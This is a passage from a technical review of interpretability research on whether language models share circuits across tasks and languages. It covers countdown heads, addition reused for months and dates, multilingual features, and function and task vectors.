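Similar answer formats can also create overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between symbolic and plain-language versions of a task, but notes that both require a yes or no answer, so they may share only the steps that produce it. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlap also includes the heads that detect repetition, so the two tasks share more than the final copying step.

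### How much overlap is a lot?

The 78% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much any two circuits overlap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They first built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks. With one standard method, the circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting other tasks' circuits.

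Much of this overlap came from MLP blocks, and the thousands of neurons in each block could be doing different things in different tasks. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so MLP blocks do not inflate their figure.

When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons instead, only the circuits for closely related tasks overlapped, and deleting a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task much more than deleting another task's circuit. But these circuits varied greatly between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

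The measured overlap between circuits depends as much on the method used to find them as on the unit of analysis. Two standard methods, both using attention heads and MLP blocks, gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 on the same task. The overlap also depends on whether researchers count parts or connections. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, found considerably more overlap in parts than in the connections between them.

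Because of these problems, the best evidence of reuse comes from experiments that identify what a part of the network does and then intervene on it in several tasks.

### Counting down to the end

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct keeps track of how much space it has left. They gave it instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When asked for fewer than 11 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the requested number.

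The researchers began by finding where the model stores the sentence length. Suppose the model writes "She looked at the stars through her telescope" when asked for eight words, and "She looked at the stars through her old brass telescope" when asked for ten. They cut off the longer sentence after "her". Then they copied activity from the eight-word prompt into the ten-word prompt at the token "-word", one layer at a time, and measured whether "telescope" became a more likely next word.

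Patching any layer from about 4 to 18 made it much more likely, but patching later layers barely increased its probability. Later tokens must therefore read the length from "-word" by layer 18.

The researchers next looked for attention heads in layer 18 that carry information from "-word" to the words of the sentence. Only three had outputs noticeably above zero. L18H28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, L18H24 becomes active around the middle, and L18H30 peaks at the end. Their combined output grows smoothly and is largest just before the target length, in both short and long sentences. The researchers identified these countdown heads by the size of their outputs, not by disabling them.

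#### From stated to inferred lengths

The model can also count down to a length that the prompt doesn't state. When a prompt contained two random strings of letters and digits, both the same length and each enclosed in backticks, the model predicted that a third string would be about as long.

To find out where the model stores this inferred length, the researchers used one prompt with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and another with strings of 10 to 24. They copied activity at the two closing backticks from the short-string prompt into the long-string prompt. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had been given the short-string prompt.

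The stored lengths also looked similar across tasks. The researchers compared the activity the countdown heads use to look up a length in three kinds of prompt: sentences with a stated length, random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind with the most similar activity. The matches fell close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. A straight line allows for different units, since a word is longer than a character.

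#### The same arrangement in another model

Claude 3.5 Haiku does something very similar when it breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that it represents both the number of characters so far and the width of the line as positions on curves. Attention heads line the two curves up. A head's attention depends on the product

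$$q_p\cdot k_\ell,$$

where $q_p$ represents the current position $p$ and $k_\ell$ the line width $\ell$. Each head has its own offset $d$, and its product is largest when $p\approx\ell-d$. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of the characters remaining. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the word it plans to write next, to decide whether the word fits.

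Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count represented in a six-dimensional part of the model's activity, and this changed where the model broke the line. Dunefsky and colleagues found the same arrangement of curves in Llama's countdown heads. This is evidence that training tends to produce the same method in different models, but it doesn't show that one model uses that method for both tasks.

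#### Where else the countdown appears

Dunefsky and colleagues looked for other uses in Llama by building probes from the output of layer 18's attention heads at a given distance from the end of a sentence. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and on 5,000 chat conversations. Another language model summarised the passages where the probes were most active, and the researchers picked out interesting ones by hand.

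The probes were active near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes (codes of a fixed length) and the cells of text tables. The researchers also found examples in haiku, lists of coin tosses and rounded numbers. The table shows how they tested each use.

| Use | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Sentences of a stated length | Patching the length changes when the model expects the final word |
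| Random strings of an inferred length | Patching the length changes where the model expects the string to end |
| DNA sequences | The model represents lengths as it does in the other tasks, and the probes are active near the end |
| Tweets, hashes, tables, haiku, coin tosses and rounded numbers | The probes are active, with no intervention |

The examples in the last row were useful for finding new cases to test, and the DNA examples led to the experiments on strings. But these examples don't show that the model uses the countdown in those texts. The probes might respond to any signal that something is about to end, and hand-picked examples can't show how often the probes are wrong.

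The two causal tests show that the model uses a stored length in both tasks, but the claim that the same heads read it in both still depends on the similarity of the representations. A more direct test would be to copy a stored length from a sentence prompt into a string prompt and check whether the string ends where the conversion predicts.

### Adding months as if they were numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to addition, using questions such as "What is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this instead of moving six places round a circle, even though it represents the months in a circle.

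The researchers showed this by patching activity from one task into another at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. Patching in activity from "6+8=" made the model answer February to a question about months. Similar patches into questions about weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Patches into questions about months worked about as well as asking the question normally.

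Patching in the opposite direction also worked. Activity from "six months after August" made the model answer an unrelated sum with 14 or 114. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted number, counting answers that were too large by 100. The model also distinguished sums such as 3 and 15 at this stage, although both correspond to March. On questions like "twenty months after October", which the model got wrong, patching often showed that it had computed the correct sum, 30, but converted it to the wrong month.

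Just 28 neurons do most of the adding in layer 18. Deleting them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%. With one exception, the neurons that mattered for tasks involving months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

The neurons behave like a set of dials with different numbers of positions. For a dial with $T$ positions, the sum of $a$ and $b$ corresponds to the angle

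$$\theta_T=\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}.$$

The model uses dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the ten-position dial points to 2 and the two-position dial points to 0 because 22 is even. No dial has 12 positions for months or 7 for days of the week.

Feucht and colleagues located the dials with probes trained only on ordinary sums. Turning the dials to a different number changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours as they predicted, although they had to make the signal ten times as strong as usual. Their evidence covers only one model and forward addition, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons can compute the month four months before July.

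#### Addition in a journal citation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which describes the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also reports that the model uses addition in text that doesn't ask for a sum. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicts the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1995 (1959 + 36).

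When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses these features to add, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. They also found the original feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out the minute an observation ended.

The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", it activates features for 4 + 5, which by default push it to output 9. Other features detect that the calculation is unfinished, and the model then uses the 9 in the multiplication.

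### A shared bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, another study of arithmetic in Llama models. They argued that Llama-3-8B relies on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method for arithmetic. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to simple patterns, such as an even number in a certain place. Each slightly raises the right answer's score, and together they usually make it the highest.

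About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for the model to do arithmetic well, and 91% of them matched a simple rule. Deleting the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When the model made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant rules, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

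These findings can be reconciled with those of Feucht and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 as a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues treat it as part of a dial. The first group shows that each neuron of this kind follows a narrow rule, and the second shows that such neurons serve several tasks. A model can therefore rely on heuristics and still share them across domains. People often overlook this possibility when they debate whether networks contain a general planner or a bag of tricks.

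Even arithmetic operations share only some of their important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation.

### Different circuits for the same task

A model may also use different machinery for questions that people would call the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject. They tested 136 pairs of related variants in three models, checking whether the circuit from one variant was faithful on the other.

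Of 136 pairs of task variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model had to remember which object was in which box. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The overlap between two circuits hardly predicted whether they transferred. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Circuits can therefore share many connections without being interchangeable.

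Rai and colleagues also showed that researchers can mistake separate circuits for a shared one. They searched for a single circuit on a mix of arithmetic problems and questions about boxes, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The combined circuit was mostly the two separate circuits put together, with only 28% of its connections appearing in both. Pooling prompts about chess and poetry could likewise produce a single "planning circuit" even if the model used mostly separate circuits for the two tasks.

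Tasks with a similar abstract structure don't necessarily share circuits either. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five models sums in digits and in words, along with several tests of grammar and vocabulary. The circuits for sums were similar in both formats but largely separate from those for language. For example, the models used largely different circuits to find which operation to do first in "6 + 2 * 5" and to find the most deeply nested phrase in a short sentence, although both tasks involve working out how the parts of an expression group together.

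Planning a chess game and planning a poem may also look alike only to us.

### Fifteen tasks in one small network

In small recurrent networks, researchers can examine how a whole set of tasks uses shared parts. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained such networks on 15 tasks that neuroscientists often use with people and animals. In one task, the network sees a direction on a circle, waits, and responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction.

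Leaving out random noise, the activity $h$ of the network's units changes according to

$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\sigma(W_{rec}h+W_{in}u+b).$$

The input $u$ includes the direction and a rule signal that specifies the task. The weights $W_{rec}$ between the units are the same for every task.

While the input stays constant, the network's activity tends to settle into certain stable states. When a task requires the network to remember a direction, these states form a ring, and the activity's position on the ring stores the direction. Several tasks used the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable pattern like this a dynamical motif. Other motifs sort directions into categories or turn a stored direction into a response.

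The researchers silenced groups of units to test whether the motifs mattered. Silencing the group that turns a stored direction into a response affected only tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another group impaired tasks that required a response in the opposite direction but had little effect on tasks that required the same direction.

The networks could also combine motifs to learn a new task. The researchers trained a network to remember a direction and, in a separate task, to respond in the opposite direction. They then froze all its weights except those for a new rule signal, and trained it on a task that required both. It learned the new task about as quickly as a network that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never practised reversing a direction learned much more slowly or failed.

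Function vectors in language models are roughly analogous to the rule signal. Adding one to a model's activations while it processes an unrelated prompt can make the model carry out a task.

Driscoll and colleagues expected limited capacity to make the networks share motifs, but networks nearly ten times as large still shared them. This is some evidence that greater capacity alone does not lead to separate machinery. However, the tasks were largely built from the same few components, which made sharing easy. A few tasks with unusual requirements, such as checking whether two directions matched, had their own motifs.

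### From a subroutine to a planner

The countdown compares a position with a target and calculates the remaining distance. This would be useful for planning, but the countdown doesn't determine which words fill the remaining space.

The patching experiment with sentences didn't test that choice, because Dunefsky and colleagues used only pairs of sentences that began with the same words. After the patch, the model just had to write "telescope" earlier. A harder test would change the stored length before the model began its sentence. If it then wrote a natural sentence of the new length, some other part of the model would have to be using the countdown to choose its words. To find out whether that part is also shared, researchers would have to disable it and see whether the model got worse at tables and haiku too.

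A similar question is how Haiku recognises when to add. Before adding, it has to recognise that a citation's year depends on the volume number and the journal's age or, with months, that August stands for 8. Researchers don't yet know how it does this. One mechanism might recognise when to add in every context and also decide when to use other subroutines, which would make it a good candidate for a general planner. Or each context might activate addition through its own cues, and only the adding would be shared. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, the experimenter chooses the task by supplying the rule signal.

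Separate planners could call the same subroutines, so even a large overlap between the circuits for planning a program and those for planning a poem would not show that the two tasks share a planner.

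## Features shared across languages

Two prompts in different languages can mean the same thing without sharing a word. If a model uses the same features for both, those features must represent something more abstract than words. Comparing a model's features across translated prompts is therefore a convenient way to look for shared machinery, and researchers have found a good deal of it.

### The opposite of "small"

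Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs looked very similar. In each one, features for smallness and for antonyms activated features for largeness. Other features detected the prompt's language from cues such as its quotation marks and caused the model to answer in that language.

The researchers divided this computation into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. They then replaced one part at a time by suppressing its features and activating others.

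| Part | Where its features are | Replacement | Haiku's new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the last token | Synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, at the word for "small" | Features for heat, from the word "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, at the last token | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

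The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that Haiku has one antonym step that serves all three languages. (Replacing the operation changes the task itself, which researchers can also do with representations extracted from worked examples.)

The synonym features had to be about six times as strong as they were in the English prompt they came from. An intervention this strong takes the model outside its normal range, so the result is weaker evidence of how it works on its own. But the answer switched at about the same strength in every language, roughly four times normal, as one would expect if the same mechanism were responding each time.

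The circuits were not identical. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages but have much influence on the answer in only one or two.

### Overlap across whole paragraphs

To see whether this sharing extends beyond simple questions, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they measured overlap as intersection over union, which is the number of features active in both a paragraph and its translation, divided by the number active in either. Because some features are active in almost any text, they also calculated this ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

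The first and last layers, which deal with particular words, had mostly language-specific features. Feature overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model, and suggests that Claude may have a kind of universal "language of thought".

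A comparison of two models can't establish a trend. Each model needs its own transcoder, so part of the difference could come from the transcoders. The measure also counts every active feature, whether or not the model uses it.

### Shared grammar

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. They examined two models: Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders to find features. These resemble transcoders but reproduce their input activity rather than a layer's output.

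For each property in each language, the researchers trained a probe on the middle layer and picked out the 32 features that most influenced it. For a given property, these sets overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in both models for most properties, so Llama's mostly English training did not prevent it from sharing grammatical features across languages.

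The researchers then deleted every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64%. These results show that the probes rely on shared features, but the model itself might not.

To test the effect on the model's own output, the researchers changed a single feature while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense or turned a singular into a plural, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. But some properties didn't respond well to a change in one feature, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each property and language. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

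### Do models think in English?

Most large models learn mainly from English text, so the features they share across languages could be English features. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Wendler and colleagues that supports this possibility. They had a model translate words between two non-English languages, decoded its activity partway through, and often got the English word.

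The usual way to decode this activity is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with other methods on the same activity, and the results disagreed. The logit lens gave a lot of weight to English, while a probe that compares the activity with what is typical for each language gave more weight to the languages in the task. Both could be right, because activity can look typically French even when an English word is the easiest to decode from it. There is no independent record of a model's inner language to check either result against.

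How much English appears inside a model also depends on the model. Bayazit and colleagues found strong signs of English in Llama-2 even when it translated between other languages, but weaker signs in two models that were more multilingual. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports English words in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, but none in mGPT, a smaller model trained on a balanced mix of languages.

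Even where English words appear, the model does not seem to compose an English sentence and then translate it. When Llama 3 translated the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, its middle layers favoured "apple" over "red" as the next word. The word was still in English, but the model was already following French word order, which puts the noun first (*pomme rouge*).

The same researchers used activation patching to separate these steps. They took a prompt that Llama 3 would continue in French with *voiture* ("car"), from *voiture verte* ("green car"). Into it they copied activity from a prompt that called for the Dutch *rode stoel* ("red chair"). The effect depended on the layer they patched:

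- From layer 14, the model wrote *verte*, the French for "green". It had taken on only the Dutch word order, with the adjective first.
- From layer 17, it wrote *groene*, the Dutch for "green".
- From layer 19, it wrote *rode*, the Dutch for "red".

Word order, language and content therefore become fixed at different depths. They became fixed in the same order in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type.

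Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the role of English by training small models themselves. The models learned from five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one more model saw no English at all. The researchers scored each feature $f$ by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

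$$H(f)=-\sum_l p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language $l$. After rescaling, a feature active in only one of the five languages scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were highest in the middle layers for every training mixture, including the one with no English. So models can develop shared features without a dominant language. But the features for other languages overlapped more with the English ones as the proportion of English text rose. The pattern was absent in models with four layers.

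In Haiku, English appears to be the default output language. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for largeness often connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features. The default need not be English alone. When *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) decoded the middle layers of a model processing English recordings with English prompts, about 53% of the leading words were English and 39% were Chinese. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites evidence that some models prefer English word order even in languages where word order is free.

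### Shared but not identical

Training on another language can change how a model represents English. In *Double Trouble* (2026), researchers trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. The bilingual models arranged English concepts differently from the English-only models, and by more than separate English-only runs differed from each other.

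Sharing can also be much weaker for complex traits than for a concept like "large". In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for the direction in Qwen3-32B's activity that separates its usual helpful-assistant behaviour from playing other characters. They repeated this in 31 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Measurement noise explains only a little of this, since two separate attempts in Swahili gave directions with a similarity of 0.886. The directions tended to be closer to English in languages with more text on the web.

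A representation of a goal that a developer finds in English text might therefore work less well in Swahili. Simple concepts such as "hot" may transfer between languages most easily.

### From shared concepts to shared planning

A model that uses the same machinery in English and Chinese may still use different machinery to plan in chess and in cooking. A sentence and its translation have the same content, so once the model has worked out what a Chinese question means, it can process it as it would the English version and change only the wording of the answer. Chess and cooking differ in their content, in the available actions and in what makes an outcome good.

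The navigation program from earlier could have menus in English, French and Chinese that all use the same maps and give the same directions. The program could still contain separate route-finders for Lisbon and Osaka, and switching between menus would not reveal this.

Some concepts apply to very different activities. A model might have a single feature for running out of time, which is active when a chess player has ten seconds left, when guests arrive before the roast is done, and when a negotiation is about to miss its deadline. But the right response is different in each case. The chess player needs a safe move that is quick to find, the cook might carve the roast and finish it in a pan, and the negotiator might accept a slightly worse offer. To choose well, a planner has to know which actions are possible and predict their effects, and the shared feature provides neither that knowledge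 nor those predictions.

Multilingual features are better evidence of a common vocabulary for describing targets than of a common process for reaching them. A common vocabulary would help a shared planner, but it would help several separate planners just as much. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a common format allows a result to be "written once and read by many neural processes".

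There is some evidence of sharing beyond translation. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal that models have one "semantic hub" for human languages and code. The proposal is based partly on experiments in which changing a model's English representations affected the code it wrote. This is still fairly close to translation, because a line of code and an English description of it can have the same content.

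The best argument for a stronger conclusion is that sharing saves capacity. A model that learns one antonym step for many languages has room to learn other things, and the same pressure could favour one planner over many. But sharing saves the most capacity when the work is the same, as it is for translations. For chess and cooking, the saving depends on how much of planning is common to both, which is what is in dispute.

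A model that shares concepts across two languages may not plan similarly in both. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, the largest model anticipated nouns when choosing English articles but showed little sign of doing so in Spanish.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) compared longer plans across languages. The researchers gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and recorded which of five tools, such as translation, search and calculation, the models chose at each step, though the tools did not run. Because a model may not repeat its own steps even in one language, they divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language. On this measure, four large models all scored between 71% and 73% when they always chose the most likely next token.

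Those figures make the plans look more alike than they are. Because there are only five tools, the steps for two unrelated tasks agree more than half the time, and correcting for this lowers the scores roughly fivefold. The differences show that the same task can lead to quite different plans in different languages. They don't show that the models have a separate planner for each language, since one planner could produce different steps because of small differences in wording.

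The models also seemed to do much of their planning in written English. Their reasoning was about 99% basic Latin characters, even when the prompt was in an Indian script. When the researchers told two of the models to reason in the language of the task, they complied less than 1% of the time. A model that handles a task well in Hindi may be translating it and then planning in English, so its success would be weak evidence of planning machinery shared between the two languages.

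Similar stages can also run on different parts of a model. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, studied how small models choose rhymes and recall facts. In both cases the model settled on a word, and attention heads then carried the choice to the output. But in Llama 3.2 1B, none of the heads that recurred across rhyming prompts were among the ten most important for facts. This result bears only loosely on planning, because the rhyme could be changed only at the last token before the model wrote it.

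Rhyming could also provide a better test in a model that does plan its couplets. Researchers could disable the features that prepare for a rhyme in English, then have the model write French couplets and English programs. If the couplets got worse but the programs didn't, the model would have planning machinery that works across languages but not across tasks.

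## Task vectors and function vectors: changing the task from inside

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", it will probably continue with "light", although the prompt contains no instructions and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model has to infer the task before it can answer, so its activity at the last arrow may include some representation of "give the opposite".

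If a model forms an internal representation of a task from examples in its prompt, an experimenter could copy that representation into the model as it processes a prompt with no examples and see whether it performs the task. This is close to the test for retargetability because it changes the model's internal state without changing the request.

### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry much of the information about the task. They did much of their work on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads. Their method has six steps:

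1. Collect prompts that demonstrate a task and that the model completes correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Make a second set of prompts in which the example answers are in random order, so that "hot" might go with "small".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
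4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the average outputs of the top heads (ten of them in GPT-J). The sum is the function vector.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of an unrelated prompt, about a third of the way up the model.

For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the average output over the set $P_t$ of prompts for task $t$ is

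$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_{\ell j}(p).$$

If $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, the head's causal effect on that prompt is

$$f(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

The function vector is the sum over the set $A$ of top heads:

$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in A}\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}.$$

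Suppose the task is antonyms and a shuffled prompt ends with "clean →". If the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10, and replacing one head's output raises this to 0.25, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.15.

With the antonym vector, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 48.2% of words without seeing any examples. With the vector for naming a country's capital, it was right 83.2% of the time. Across six tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples.

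The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but when the capital vector is added, it continues with "you think of Amsterdam". After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

Because Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over all tasks before ranking the heads, they used the same ten heads for every task. This is good evidence that the model has shared machinery for passing on which task to do. But the heads don't seem to do the tasks themselves. Adding a function vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that the vector works by triggering computation in the layers after the one where it is added.

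A simpler explanation is that the vector just makes certain answers more likely, such as the names of capitals. When Todd and colleagues decoded the capital vector directly into words, the top five were all capital cities, while the antonym vector gave words like "negate" and "counterpart". They then built new vectors that matched only the 100 most likely words of each original. The new antonym vector was right just 4.8% of the time, so the original must contain more than a list of likely words. But the new capital vector was still right 58.1% of the time.

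### Three kinds of task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the whole residual stream instead of the outputs of selected heads. They gave a model several examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the middle-layer stream at the last arrow. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the stream at the arrow with the saved one. Because they used a dummy query, the saved stream couldn't contain the answer for corn.

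The experiments covered 18 tasks in models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. With a task vector instead of examples, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10% to 20% with neither.

A stricter experiment used a vector from a different task than the one demonstrated in the prompt. For instance, the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from changing a letter to upper case. The model performed the vector's task in 77% of cases. When the prompt showed how to put verbs in the past tense and the vector came from putting them in the "-ing" form, it did so in 95%.

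Hendel and colleagues took the name "task vector" from research on model editing, where it means a direction in a model's weight space. The three kinds of vector differ in how researchers obtain and use them.

| Vector | What it contains | How researchers get it | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | The summed average outputs of a few attention heads | From prompts with examples, after testing which heads matter | Add it to the residual stream |
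| Task vector from activity | The whole residual stream at one token and layer | From a prompt with examples and a dummy query | Overwrite the residual stream |
| Task vector from weights | The difference between a model's weights before and after further training | By training the model on the task | Add it to the weights |

The weight-based kind is more like the weight transplants in the Craftax agent, because the model has to train on the new task first. The other two kinds come from the model's activity while it processes examples, and they don't change its weights.

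### A vector can carry the form of the answer

When researchers swapped the antonym and synonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the change worked in several languages. Function vectors are less abstract. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended questions in two languages and from multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

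To look for something more abstract, Opiełka and colleagues selected heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They summed these heads' outputs to get "concept vectors". In Llama 3.1 70B, the 50 best heads for concept vectors and the 50 best for function vectors had only one head in common.

They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. For "salty", the model normally preferred the French *salé*. An antonym function vector from English open-ended questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French questions favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice questions mostly favoured an opening bracket. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But concept vectors generally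 had weaker effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they did very little when the prompt had no examples.

This could make it harder to find a goal inside a network. When parts are ranked by their effect on the output, the highest-ranked ones may mix the goal with the usual way of responding to it, while a purer representation of the goal may rank lower.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated two things a model has to do with examples. If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model has to recognise that the answer should be one of these labels and learn which reviews get which label. They rated every attention head on both jobs by how its output affected the scores of the possible labels.

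They then removed the top 3% of heads of each kind from Llama-3-8B and tested it on seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of its answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The recognition heads were also more similar from one dataset to another.

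Vectors made from the recognition heads restored most of the accuracy on classification without examples. That would make sense if the model could already detect whether a review was positive and mainly needed information about how to answer. When the task was to write a review with a given sentiment, vectors from the learning heads worked better.

In a small model, a vector may control only the kind of answer. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) added a vector for capitals to GPT-2 small. The model named a capital city in all 120 tests, but almost never the right one.

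### No single place to write the task

Adler and colleagues also found a cheaper way to choose the heads. They first predict what each head would output at a colon if it paid attention to each word as much as it does on average in ordinary text. They then subtract this prediction $\hat z$ from the head's average output $z$ on prompts for the task:

$$r=\mathbb{E}[z]-\hat z.$$

Heads with the longest $r$ behave unusually on that task. The method needs only one run per prompt and no shuffled prompts. Researchers can build the vector by summing either the heads' ordinary average outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, or their deviations $r$. The table shows the share of correct answers Gemma-2-2B gives without examples.

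| Task | Heads chosen by causal effect, average outputs | Same heads, deviations | Heads chosen by deviation, average outputs | Same heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
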